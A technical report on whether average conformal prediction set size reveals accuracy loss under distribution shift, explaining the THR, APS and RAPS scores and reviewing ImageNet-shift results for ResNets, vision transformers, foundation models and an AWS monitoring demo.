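# Does average conformal prediction set size track accuracy loss under distribution shift?

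## How prediction sets are built and what "tracking accuracy" could mean

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single guess with a set of labels. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal, by giving each class a probability. Ordinarily the user takes the most probable class. With conformal prediction the user takes every label that fits the input well enough, perhaps one for a clear photograph and a dozen for a blurred one. The cutoff for "well enough" is chosen using labelled examples so that the sets contain the true label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents this as a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

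Measuring a deployed classifier's accuracy requires true labels for the new data, which are expensive to collect. Average prediction set size can be computed without those labels, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes set size as an indicator of how certain the model is. A team whose average set size grows from 1.2 to 1.8 labels may therefore conclude that accuracy has dropped. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the sets are built and what the team means by "tracking accuracy".

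### From probabilities to a set

Split conformal prediction is the version in common use. It uses an already trained model and a set of labelled examples that were not used to train it, called the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes.

The user picks a tolerable error rate α, which makes the target coverage (the share of prediction sets meant to contain the true label) 1 − α. The user also chooses a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate label fits an input according to the model. The user computes this score for the true label of each of the n calibration examples, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the calibration threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

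The n + 1 is a small correction for the finite sample. With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the position is 450.9 rounded up, so the threshold is the 451st score instead of the 450th. The correction has a larger effect when there are very few examples. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) appends an infinite score to the end of the list. With eight examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the ninth score, which is infinite, so every set contains every label.

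Most conformal prediction work on image classifiers uses one of three scores. In the definitions below, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ … are the model's probabilities sorted from highest to lowest, and r is the candidate label's rank in that order.

- Threshold score (THR, also LAC): s = 1 − pᵣ
- Adaptive score (APS): s = p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵣ
- Regularised adaptive score (RAPS): s = p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵣ + λ · max(0, r − k)

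THR comes from Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman's *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). It scores each candidate label using only that label's probability, so a THR set holds every label whose probability reaches a cutoff τ, equal to one minus the calibration threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates note that THR gives the smallest sets on average but covers hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. Romano, Sesia and Candès designed APS to even this out in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020). APS adds up probabilities from the top label down to the candidate. Its sets are large because a model with a thousand classes usually spreads a little probability over hundreds of them. RAPS, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates, Malik and Jordan in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), adds a penalty of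 λ to a label's score for each place it ranks below k, which keeps labels in the tail out of the set.

To see how the methods differ, take nine calibration photographs and α = 0.2, and suppose that the THR scores of their true labels are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The threshold is the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.80, so τ is 0.20. Suppose that the eighth-lowest score is 0.96 under both APS and RAPS (the two agree whenever the true labels of the photographs around that position are among the model's top k, where no penalty applies). For a new photograph, the model divides its probability among four animals. The table uses λ = 0.1 and k = 2 for RAPS.

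| Label | Probability | THR score | APS score | RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox squirrel | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Grey squirrel | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chipmunk | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Marmot | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| *Calibration threshold* | | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| *Labels in the set* | | 2 | 3 | 2 |

THR and RAPS both return the two squirrels, and APS also includes the chipmunk. The photograph and the model are the same in every column, so a mean set size is hard to interpret without knowing which score produced it. The scores also give very different set sizes on real data. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated all three scores to 90% coverage on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one model, the vision transformer ViT-B,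 the mean size was 1.19 with THR, 1.54 with RAPS and 4.64 with APS.

Sets can also be empty. A THR set is empty when the model spreads its probability so thinly that no label reaches τ. An APS set, as defined above, can be empty when the model is nearly certain. If the top label has probability 0.98 and the threshold is 0.96, even that label is over the limit. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by always adding the label at which the running total reaches the threshold. On the photograph in the table, that variant would add the marmot and return all four animals. Another common variant, which *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023) writes out for RAPS, counts only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability, so two runs on the same data can give slightly different set sizes.

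### What the guarantee covers, and what a frozen threshold loses

If the calibration examples and the new example come independently from the same distribution, the set contains the true label with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The upper limit also requires random tie-breaking. The lower limit holds under a slightly weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that the examples would be just as probable in any other order.

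The coverage follows from a counting argument. Suppose the score of the new photograph's true label and the nine calibration scores are exchangeable, with no ties. When the ten scores are ranked, the new one is equally likely to hold any position. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is among the lowest eight, which happens eight times in ten, the target rate. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets. If the scores are pure noise, the sets are random selections of labels, just large enough to hit the target.

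The guarantee is an average in two senses, and both matter for monitoring. It averages over possible calibration samples, so any single threshold gives coverage slightly off target. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, it typically falls between 88% and 92%. The guarantee also averages over inputs. In their example, 90% of the population is in group A and 10% is in group B. If the sets always cover A and never cover B, coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds.

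Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Teams usually set the threshold once on labelled source data and keep it fixed in deployment. The procedure still returns sets that look the same as before, but the counting argument no longer applies to them because the new scores come from a different distribution. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* that no coverage guarantee is possible without some restriction on the shift. Angelopoulos and Bates reproduce a bound based on the total variation distance ε between source and deployment data (the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event). For an ordinary unweighted threshold, coverage is at least 1 − α − 2ε, so an ε of 0.05 could lower coverage from a 90% target to 80%. However, nobody knows ε in deployment, and coverage can also rise if the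 new inputs happen to be easier.

Some methods update the threshold as data arrive, but many of them need fresh labels, and a moving threshold also changes what we can infer from set size. The rest of this report uses a frozen threshold by default, partly because that is when someone without labels would most want a warning.

### The identity behind the disagreement

Accuracy is the share of inputs whose top-ranked label is the true one, and accuracy loss is how much that share falls from the source data to the deployment data. Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. Mean set size is the average number of labels per set. After calibration, only mean set size can be computed without labels, which is why the survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) classes it as an "a priori" metric. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*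 (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) makes the same division between "prior" criteria, which ignore the test labels, and "observed" criteria, which use them.

Under all three scores, the top-ranked label has the lowest score, so it enters any set first. If no set is empty, coverage is therefore at least as high as accuracy, and the difference is the share of inputs on which the top-ranked label is wrong but the set contains the true label.

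The link to set size takes one line. Every set C for an input with true label y consists of the true label, if it is there, and of wrong labels:

|C| = (1 if y is in C, otherwise 0) + (number of wrong labels in C)

Averaging over a batch gives

mean set size = coverage + mean number of wrong labels included.

Mean set size equals coverage plus the mean number of wrong labels per set, for any model, score and threshold, with or without shift. Vovk and colleagues use the special case in which the sets are valid, so coverage equals its target and mean size is the mean number of wrong labels plus a constant. On source data, mean size therefore measures how many wrong labels the sets contain, up to that constant. Under shift, coverage can change, and a fall in coverage can offset a rise in wrong labels. If coverage falls by 0.3 while the sets take in 0.3 more wrong labels per input, mean size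 does not change. Mean size grows as coverage falls only if the mean number of wrong labels rises by more than coverage drops.

A small example has 100 source photographs and 100 photographs after a shift, with the prediction sets made up as follows.

| What the set contains | Source data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The true label only | 70 | 30 |
| The true label and one wrong label | 20 | 20 |
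| One wrong label only | 10 | 50 |
| *Coverage* | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| *Wrong labels per set* | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| *Mean set size* | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Coverage has fallen by 40 points, but the mean set size is unchanged. The distribution of sizes is also unchanged, with 80 sets of one label and 20 of two, so a histogram would not show the drop either. If the top guess is right in 12 of the 20 two-label cases both before and after the shift, accuracy has fallen from 82% to 42%.

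These figures are invented, but they are close to a real case. Kasa and Taylor froze a THR threshold for ViT-B on ImageNet and applied it to ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ResNet-50, an older network, misclassifies. Mean set size barely changed, from 1.19 to 1.20, while coverage fell from 0.900 to 0.486 and accuracy from 84.6% to 43.1%. By the identity, the mean number of wrong labels per set rose from about 0.29 to about 0.71. ImageNet-A is a severe test by construction, and this result covers one model, one score and one dataset, so it shows only that the cancellation can happen on real data. How often it happens, and with which models, are empirical questions.

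### Kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" covers several changes that have little in common beyond breaking exchangeability.

Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that predicts disease from MRI scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used in a hospital where 95% of patients are adults. If we know the ratio of each input's new probability to its old one, we can reweight the calibration scores by that ratio and recover the guarantee. Without the ratio, the frozen threshold stays tuned to the calibration population instead of the new one.

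Corruption shift degrades the inputs, for example with noise, blur or low contrast. The benchmark ImageNet-C artificially applies each corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity, so it is convenient for testing whether set size rises with severity. A blurred photograph of a squirrel still shows a squirrel, so one can regard corruption as an extreme covariate shift. However, reweighting the calibration data does not help much if they contain no blurred photographs.

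In subpopulation shift, the proportions of known groups change, or new subgroups of known classes appear, as when a classifier trained on some breeds of dog is tested on others. The MRI example also fits here, because the categories of shift overlap. In the population with groups A and B, a change in proportions alone lowers coverage from 90% to 50% if the deployment data are half A and half B, even though the model, the threshold and each individual's prediction set stay the same.

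Concept change alters the relation between inputs and labels. For example, a bank may redefine which transactions count as fraud, so that a label that was correct for a record becomes wrong for an identical one. Set size cannot reflect this change if the inputs stay the same, because the sets depend only on the inputs and the model.

### Four things "tracks" could mean

People who disagree about whether set size tracks accuracy are sometimes making compatible claims, because "tracks" can have a weak or a very demanding meaning.

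In the weakest sense of tracking, mean set size is higher on the shifted data than on the source data when accuracy is lower. Testing this takes one comparison per shift. ViT-B on ImageNet-A nearly fails the test, since mean size rises by only 0.01 labels while accuracy falls by more than 41 points. Even when size moves in the right direction, the amount it rises may not show how much accuracy was lost. A rise of 0.3 labels may go with a loss of 2 points on one dataset and 30 on another.

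Ranking is a stricter test than direction, because it requires that, across many shifted datasets, those with larger sets have lower accuracy. The usual measure is the rank correlation between set size and accuracy loss, which is 1 when the two orders agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose that three batches have mean sizes of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4 and accuracies of 78%, 70% and 45%. Size ranks them perfectly, which is enough to decide which batch to label first but doesn't give an accuracy figure for any of them. If the sizes of the last two were swapped, all three would still exceed a source mean of 1.2, so direction would hold, but the ranking would wrongly put the 70% batch ahead of the 45% batch for labeling.

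Estimating accuracy from set size means predicting a number, such as 70% accuracy on a given batch. This requires a function from size to accuracy that has been shown to hold on shifts not used to fit it. Average set size is the sum of coverage and the average number of wrong labels per set, both of which are unknown, so size alone does not determine either without a further assumption. Even if coverage were known, accuracy would still have to be inferred from it. The natural measure of such an estimate is its average error in percentage points, which can be large even when set size and accuracy have a high rank correlation.

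Tracking accuracy could also mean triggering an alarm when accuracy falls, which is probably what most monitoring teams have in mind. This requires a limit on mean set size that is very likely to be exceeded when accuracy has fallen by an amount that matters, with a tolerable rate of false alarms when nothing has gone wrong. Sampling noise alone causes some false alarms. If set sizes on source data have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean over a batch of 500 inputs has a standard error of about 0.07. A limit two standard errors above the source mean would then trigger an alarm on roughly 2% of ordinary batches, or about eight false alarms a year for a team checking one batch a day.

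Conformal methods can control the false alarm rate. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an outlier detector that scores clean data, takes the same corrected quantile as before, and flags anything above it. It is guaranteed to flag at most a share α of fresh clean inputs. The guarantee would extend to monitoring if each batch were treated as one input, with its mean set size as the score, as long as clean batches are exchangeable with one another. A 1% false alarm rate would require at least 99 clean batches for calibration. The guarantee applies only when there is no shift. It doesn't limit how often the monitor misses a drop in accuracy, or how often it flags a harmless shift, in which the model's probabilities flatten and the sets grow while the top guess stays right.

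## The case that sets grow as accuracy falls

Suppose a classifier has a frozen THR threshold, and a label enters the prediction set when the model gives it a probability of at least τ = 0.15. For a clear photograph of a fox squirrel, the model gives 0.92 to fox squirrel, 0.05 to grey squirrel and 0.03 to chipmunk, so the set holds one label. For a photograph taken in fog, it gives 0.48, 0.27 and 0.16 to the same three animals and 0.09 to marmot, so the set holds three. If a camera starts sending mostly foggy photographs like this one, the mean set size rises towards three, and this rise can be measured without labelling any photographs.

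Set size is most closely linked to accuracy when the model is calibrated, meaning that labels given a probability of 0.48 are correct 48% of the time. Accuracy then equals the average probability of the top label, which is 92% on photographs like the clear one and 48% on photographs like the foggy one. Coverage equals the total probability inside the set, which falls only from 0.92 to 0.91. Since mean set size is coverage plus the mean number of wrong labels, the growth from one label to three comes from wrong labels, which rise from 0.08 to 2.09 per set. In this ideal case, the same flattening of the probabilities enlarges the sets and lowers accuracy.

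Probabilities rarely stay this accurate under distribution shift, so the argument also needs measurements on real models.

### The ImageNet measurements

Kasa and Taylor describe their 2023 workshop paper as the first evaluation of conformal prediction under distribution shift on large-scale datasets and models. They tested six ImageNet classifiers: two ResNets (a convolutional design) and four vision transformers of the ViT and DeiT types. They used half of the ImageNet validation photographs to set a threshold for 90% coverage, then applied that threshold to the other half and to every shifted test set. They averaged the results over ten different calibration splits.

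Kasa and Taylor used four families of shifted data. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh set of 10,000 photographs whose collectors copied the original procedure as closely as they could, so the shift should be small. They took the brightness, contrast, motion blur and Gaussian noise corruptions from ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ImageNet-A, the severe test described earlier, has 7,500 photographs. An appendix adds ImageNet-W, which places a translucent watermark on the validation photographs.

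The ResNet-50 results with THR best support the view that sets grow as accuracy falls. The table orders them by accuracy. Its last column is mean size minus coverage, and the ImageNet-C rows are averages over the five severities.

| Test data | Accuracy | Coverage | Mean set size | Wrong labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 76.1% | 0.899 | 2.05 | 1.15 |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 65.0% | 0.827 | 2.52 | 1.69 |
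| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 0.809 | 2.46 | 1.65 |
| ImageNet-W | 48.7% | 0.657 | 3.07 | 2.41 |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 36.2% | 0.528 | 3.10 | 2.57 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 0.504 | 3.37 | 2.87 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 35.7% | 0.512 | 2.66 | 2.15 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 32.9% | 0.485 | 2.94 | 2.46 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.03% | 0.029 | 3.08 | 3.05 |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell and its mean prediction set size rose on all eight shifted datasets, so set size tracked accuracy loss in direction. Mean size rose because the sets gained more wrong labels than they lost true ones. On ImageNet-R, for example, coverage dropped by about 0.40 while the number of wrong labels per set rose by about 1.72, for a net rise of 1.32.

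Set size does less well on stricter tests. Sets are smaller on ImageNet-A, where the model is almost always wrong, than on ImageNet-R, where it is right more than a third of the time. Estimating accuracy from set size is even riskier. Mean size rose by about 0.03 labels for each point of accuracy lost on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. Applying that rate to the contrast-corrupted photographs, where mean size rose by 0.61 labels, would give an estimated loss of about 19 points, but the true loss was about 40.

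ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same network, also produced larger prediction sets on all eight shifted datasets. The four transformers were less consistent, with mean THR set size rising in 23 of 32 comparisons but falling for all four models on ImageNet-R. This early result is good evidence that sets can grow as accuracy falls on a standard network. It is weaker evidence about the networks that teams deploy now, because it covers few models and the consistent growth came from ResNets, a design from 2015.

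Kasa and Taylor also tried conformal training, which penalises large sets while the network is learning. They compared ResNet-50 models trained with and without this penalty at a target coverage of 99%. On source data, the mean set size was 29.89 labels with the penalty and 32.21 without. On ImageNet-V2, where each model lost about 12 points of accuracy, the means were 46.99 and 50.79, so both grew by a little under 60%. The penalty made sets smaller but left their relative growth almost unchanged, at least on this mild shift.

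In these papers, more accurate models tend to have smaller sets. On Kasa and Taylor's source data, for example, ViT-B has a much smaller mean THR size than ResNet-50. But this compares different models, each with its own threshold, on the same photographs, whereas a monitoring team has one model and one threshold, and its data change. Even a strong relation across models doesn't guarantee that one model's sets will grow as its accuracy falls.

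### The entropy argument

Kasa and Taylor call larger sets a proxy for the model's increased uncertainty. Kasa and colleagues, in a paper that the UAI conference published in 2025, looked for that uncertainty directly in the probabilities, using entropy:

h(x) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over all labels y.

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.33 for the clear squirrel photograph above and 1.22 for the foggy one.

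Kasa and colleagues averaged the model's entropy and its probability for the true label over the images in each of a range of ImageNet variants. Datasets with higher average entropy had lower average probability on the true label. This is evidence that entropy, which can be computed without labels, rises as the model does worse. Kasa and colleagues reason that a less probable true label is less likely to reach the THR cutoff, so the sets should be larger when entropy is higher.

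That last step has a gap if we read it as support for monitoring. "Should be larger" describes what the sets need in order to keep covering the true label, but a frozen threshold does not ensure that they grow. Suppose the model gives a third photograph 0.80 for one label and 0.005 for each of 40 others. Its entropy is 1.24, almost the same as for the foggy squirrel, yet with τ = 0.15 its set holds one label instead of three. Entropy includes the probability spread across many unlikely labels, while a THR set ignores it.

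The same paper also found that the average top probability fell under shift, as the view predicts. The variance of the model's probabilities usually fell too, which Kasa and colleagues read as the variance wrongly indicating less uncertainty. If they took the variance across labels, a simpler reading is that the drop reflects flattening, because that variance is lowest when all labels are equally probable. All three measures would then be consistent with flatter probabilities on shifted data.

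Flatter probabilities did not reliably produce larger sets, though. Kasa and colleagues ran several networks on 19 types of corruption and found that ordinary set sizes stayed nearly constant whatever the coverage, which they call undesirable in a method meant to convey uncertainty. Because these sets did not reflect enough of the entropy in the predictions, they multiply every probability by a high quantile of the entropy on the unlabelled test data (the 90th percentile for a 90% target) whenever that quantile exceeds 1, so more labels pass the old cutoff. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, this raised the mean size from 3.4 to 9.1 and coverage from 0.50 to 0.61.

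### Newer models

Foundation models are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) studied 17 of them in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* and tested three under shift. The three were DINOv2-B, a transformer trained on images alone; VICReg, a convolutional network also trained on images alone; and CLIP, a transformer trained on images paired with text. The team froze each network, trained a linear classifier on top, and set the threshold on ImageNet for 90% coverage. Each cell below gives the mean THR set size, with coverage in brackets.

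| Test data | DINOv2-B | VICReg | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 1.36 (0.900) | 3.08 (0.900) | 3.03 (0.900) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.38 (0.879) | 3.15 (0.867) | 2.88 (0.877) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.35 (0.884) | 3.49 (0.826) | 3.16 (0.877) |
| ImageNet-R | 1.31 (0.867) | 5.84 (0.761) | 3.38 (0.893) |
| ImageNet-A | 1.63 (0.646) | 8.43 (0.531) | 6.79 (0.648) |

Coverage fell in all twelve shifted cells, and mean size rose in nine of them. VICReg's sets grew steadily as coverage fell, as the view predicts. CLIP's sets more than doubled on ImageNet-A, but on the milder shifts they barely changed or shrank slightly. DINOv2-B's set size gives almost no signal. On ImageNet-A, its coverage dropped by 25 points while its mean size rose by 0.27, much less than the reported spread of ±1.76 around that mean. Across the shift experiments, sets grew most on the hardest datasets, and most of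 all with APS, which keeps coverage closer to the target.

These numbers support the view only indirectly, because the table of shift results doesn't report accuracy. Coverage is the closest substitute, but it can hold steady while accuracy falls. The description of the experiment also refers to testing on "the ImageNet version used for adaptation", which could mean that the team retrained the linear layer for each shifted dataset. If so, the model had already seen data like the test data, and the shift was milder than the one a deployed model would face.

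A more recent paper, *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP on images with Gaussian noise, JPEG compression or motion blur at severities from 1 to 5. The models were used as zero-shot classifiers, which choose a label by comparing the image with the class names in text and need no ImageNet training. The average APS set grew with severity for all three models, and coverage fell, from 0.905 to 0.866 for CLIP and from 0.885 to 0.700 for SigLIP. Under the heaviest noise, the mean set held between 146 and 271 of the 1,000 classes, large enough that a monitor could hardly miss the change. However, the experiment covers three of the ImageNet-C corruptions on a subset of 5,000 images, and the size result is for APS. It extends the pattern to newer models but does not show whether THR sets grow too.

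### The view in use

*Monitoring LLM Uncertainty in Financial Services on AWS*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends that financial firms track average prediction set size. Banks often learn the right answer to a credit or compliance question only weeks or months after the model answers, so they can't compute accuracy as they go. In the recommended setup, the system records the size of every prediction set and raises an alarm when the average gets too high. It also sends every question whose set holds more than one label to a human reviewer.

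The AWS guidance describes a rising average set size as "an output-side symptom of drift". It pairs the average with a separate check for changes in the inputs, and advises teams to recalibrate once they have confirmed the drift. It uses set size to help detect drift rather than to estimate accuracy.

The advice comes with a demonstration in which Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, answered four-option multiple-choice questions on econometrics, marketing, management and sociology. AWS calibrated a THR threshold on 306 questions and ran three batches, adding 40 difficult questions to the last.

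| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean set size | 1.62 | 1.70 | 2.28 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 77.4% | 62.1% |
| Coverage | 93.9% | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Size rose as accuracy fell, and coverage stayed above its 90% target, much as in the squirrel example. But AWS chose as its difficult questions the ones on which the model was least confident. The threshold of 0.85 includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the top answer has a probability of 0.55 or less, the other three share at least 0.45, so at least one of them reaches 0.15 and the set holds at least two answers. Choosing low-confidence questions therefore enlarges the sets by arithmetic. The demonstration shows how the alarm would work, and that this model is less accurate when it is less confident. It can't show that set size would detect a drop in accuracy that arose some other way.

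### What the view needs in order to hold

This mechanism requires the model's probabilities to flatten as errors rise, but with THR, too much flattening empties the sets. Suppose τ is 0.15 and the model splits its probability evenly over several labels. With two labels the set holds two, and with six, at 0.167 each, it holds six. With seven, each has only 0.143, so the set is empty. Mean size can therefore rise at first and then collapse as the inputs get worse. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports such a collapse on ImageNet-C with a threshold calibrated on clean photographs. At the highest contrast severity, 75.7% of the sets were empty, the mean size was 0.317 and coverage was 0.053. An alarm triggered only by growth would miss this, but one that also flags unusually small averages or counts empty sets would detect it.

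Adding a lower limit does not help with errors that the model makes with high confidence. Sets grow as accuracy falls only if the model loses confidence on the inputs it gets wrong, by enough for other labels to reach the cutoff. ResNet-50 and VICReg largely did so in the experiments above, but ViT-B did not, and its mean THR size on ImageNet-A barely changed. If the model had given "marmot" a probability of 0.92 for the foggy squirrel, the set would have contained only that wrong label, and the average set size would have looked the same as on a clear day.

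## The case that sets stay small while coverage collapses

With enough confident errors like the "marmot" set, accuracy can collapse while the mean set size stays the same. Empty sets also hide the loss, because each one misses the true label and lowers the mean.

### Confident errors

If the top label has a probability above 1 − τ, all the other labels together have less than τ, so none can enter a THR set. With τ = 0.15, every photograph whose top probability exceeds 0.85 gets a set of one label. Coverage equals accuracy on those photographs because the set contains only the top guess. The set size is one whether that guess is right 95% of the time or 20%. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, the number of one-label sets holding a wrong label rose from 10 to 50, while the mean set size stayed at 1.20.

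A model is overconfident when its labels are right less often than their probabilities imply. Calibrating the threshold τ compensates for overconfidence on the source data. If the model is often confidently wrong there, many true labels in the calibration data have very low probabilities, so τ is low and the sets include more labels. But τ is then fixed, so if the model is more overconfident on the new data, τ will be too high to include many of the true labels.

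### ViT-B, an accurate model with small sets

ResNet-50 gave the best evidence that sets grow as accuracy falls. ViT-B, the most accurate of the six models Kasa and Taylor tested, behaves differently. The table shows its THR results, ordered by accuracy. The ImageNet-C rows are averages over five severities, and the last column is mean size minus coverage.

| Test data | Accuracy | Coverage | Mean set size | Wrong labels per set |
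|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 84.6% | 0.900 | 1.19 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-W | 79.3% | 0.855 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 79.3% | 0.856 | 1.22 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.0% | 0.805 | 1.22 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 67.4% | 0.728 | 1.16 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 66.6% | 0.718 | 1.16 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 65.1% | 0.682 | 1.04 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.8% | 0.581 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
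| ImageNet-A | 43.1% | 0.486 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell by 28 points and the sets got smaller. Mean set size equals coverage plus the average number of wrong labels per set. It fell from 1.19 on source data (0.90 coverage plus 0.29 wrong labels) to 0.95 on ImageNet-R (0.58 plus 0.37), because coverage dropped by 0.32 while wrong labels rose by only 0.08.

Mean set size is between 0.95 and 1.22 in every row. The three mildest shifts raise it by 0.03, and it then falls with accuracy until ImageNet-A. Excluding ImageNet-A, treating larger sets as a sign of lower accuracy would rank the shifted datasets in nearly the reverse of the correct order, because the three largest means belong to the three datasets on which ViT-B is most accurate. An alarm that fires at 1.22 would flag those three and miss noise, blur, contrast and ImageNet-R.

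This contradicts Kasa and Taylor's own summary, which lists growing sets among the main findings and says the findings hold "across all CP methods and model architectures". In their detailed results, THR sets shrank in nine of the 32 comparisons for transformers, including four for ViT-B. With THR, the summary is right for the two ResNets. Kasa and Taylor also reasonably conclude from the coverage figures that the larger transformers degrade least under shift (0.58 for ViT-B on ImageNet-R against 0.50 for ResNet-50). That does not imply that set size is a better monitor for those models, and for ViT-B it was a worse one.

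Averaging over severities also hides how far coverage fell. Under contrast corruption, ViT-B's coverage went from 0.853 at severity 1 to 0.280 at severity 5, while the mean set size over all five severities was 1.04.

The mean set size of 0.95 on ImageNet-R also shows that confident errors do not account for all of the misses. A non-empty set has at least one label, so a mean of 0.95 requires at least 5% of the sets to be empty. The share could be as high as 42%, the share of sets that missed the true label. Kasa and Taylor do not report how many sets were empty, so their results can't be used to determine how the misses divide between empty sets and confident errors.

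### The same set size at very different coverage

Kasa and colleagues ran the same kind of test a year later in *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, published at UAI in 2025. The figures here come from the 2024 version. They again calibrated a THR threshold on clean ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target and kept it fixed. ViT-B's coverage was 0.58 with a mean set size of 0.9 on ImageNet-R, and 0.47 with a mean set size of 1.2 on ImageNet-A. Kasa and Taylor worked on both papers, and the datasets overlap, so this is closer to a repeat than to an independent check.

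Their ResNet-50 results show a different weakness. The mean set size was 3.4 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but coverage was 0.50 on ImageNet-R and 0.03 on ImageNet-A. The mean size was 2.5 on the milder ImageNet-V2, so an alarm for set growth might have gone off on the other two. But the team could not have told from set size whether half of the sets still held the right answer or almost none did.

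The exact set size on ImageNet-A is uncertain. An appendix table in the same version lists a coverage of 0.07 and a mean size of 1.5 for the frozen threshold, with no explanation of the difference. Coverage collapsed either way, but if 1.5 is right, the sets were smaller on ImageNet-A than on the nearly unshifted ImageNet-V2, which would make the monitoring problem worse.

Kasa and colleagues also tested a stream of photographs whose corruption severity changes over time. In the gradual version, severity rises from 1 to 5 and comes back down, with a random type of corruption at each step. The frozen threshold gave an average coverage of 0.59 and a mean set size of 3.1. In the sudden version, where severity alternates between 1 and 5, coverage was again 0.59 and the mean set size was 2.8.

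They also measured the worst stretch of 128 consecutive photographs, which is close to what a team with a running average would see. In the gradual version, coverage in the worst window was about 0.20, which is 0.70 below target. The largest mean set size in any window was 3.6, only half a label above the average for the whole stream. In Kasa and Taylor's tests, ResNet-50 averaged about two labels per set on clean data, so if the model here was similar, an alarm for growth in set size could well have gone off, but the average could not show how severe the failure was.

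FACI, which receives the true label after every prediction and adjusts its threshold accordingly, held coverage at 0.90 on the gradual stream with a mean set size of 101 labels, more than thirty times that of the frozen sets.

Kasa and colleagues concluded that ordinary set sizes barely vary whatever the coverage. They based this on a separate experiment that tested several networks on 19 types of corruption and averaged the results over severity. The ViT-B figures above agree with their conclusion. It is slightly too strong for ResNet-50, whose sets do grow under most shifts, but the growth levels off while coverage keeps falling.

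### Empty sets

Probabilities add up to one, so a THR set can hold at most 1/τ labels. With τ = 0.15 the limit is six. With τ above one half the limit is one, so as a model's probabilities flatten, a set can lose its only label but never gain one, and the mean size can only fall. A cutoff this high is not unusual, since it arises at a 90% target whenever a model gives the true label more than half of the probability on at least nine in ten source photographs.

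*Predicted Class Correction*, the October 2026 paper whose contrast result came up in the last section, has the most detailed measurements of empty sets. It is about setting separate thresholds for rare classes, so it uses corrupted photographs only as a stress test and makes no claim about coverage on them. Its standard set-up is a linear classifier on top of SimCLRv2, a network pre-trained without labels, with the THR score and a 90% target. The stress test applies a threshold calibrated on clean photographs to 15 types of ImageNet-C corruption, at severities 3 and 5.

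The table shows a selection of the 30 results. The last column is the share of sets that contain at least one label but not the true one, which equals 100% minus the shares of covered and empty sets.

| Test data | Coverage | Mean set size | Empty sets | Sets with only wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 0.901 | 1.21 | not reported | not reported |
| Brightness, severity 3 | 0.841 | 1.345 | 6.3% | 9.6% |
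| Brightness, severity 5 | 0.746 | 1.362 | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Contrast, severity 3 | 0.600 | 1.297 | 17.1% | 22.9% |
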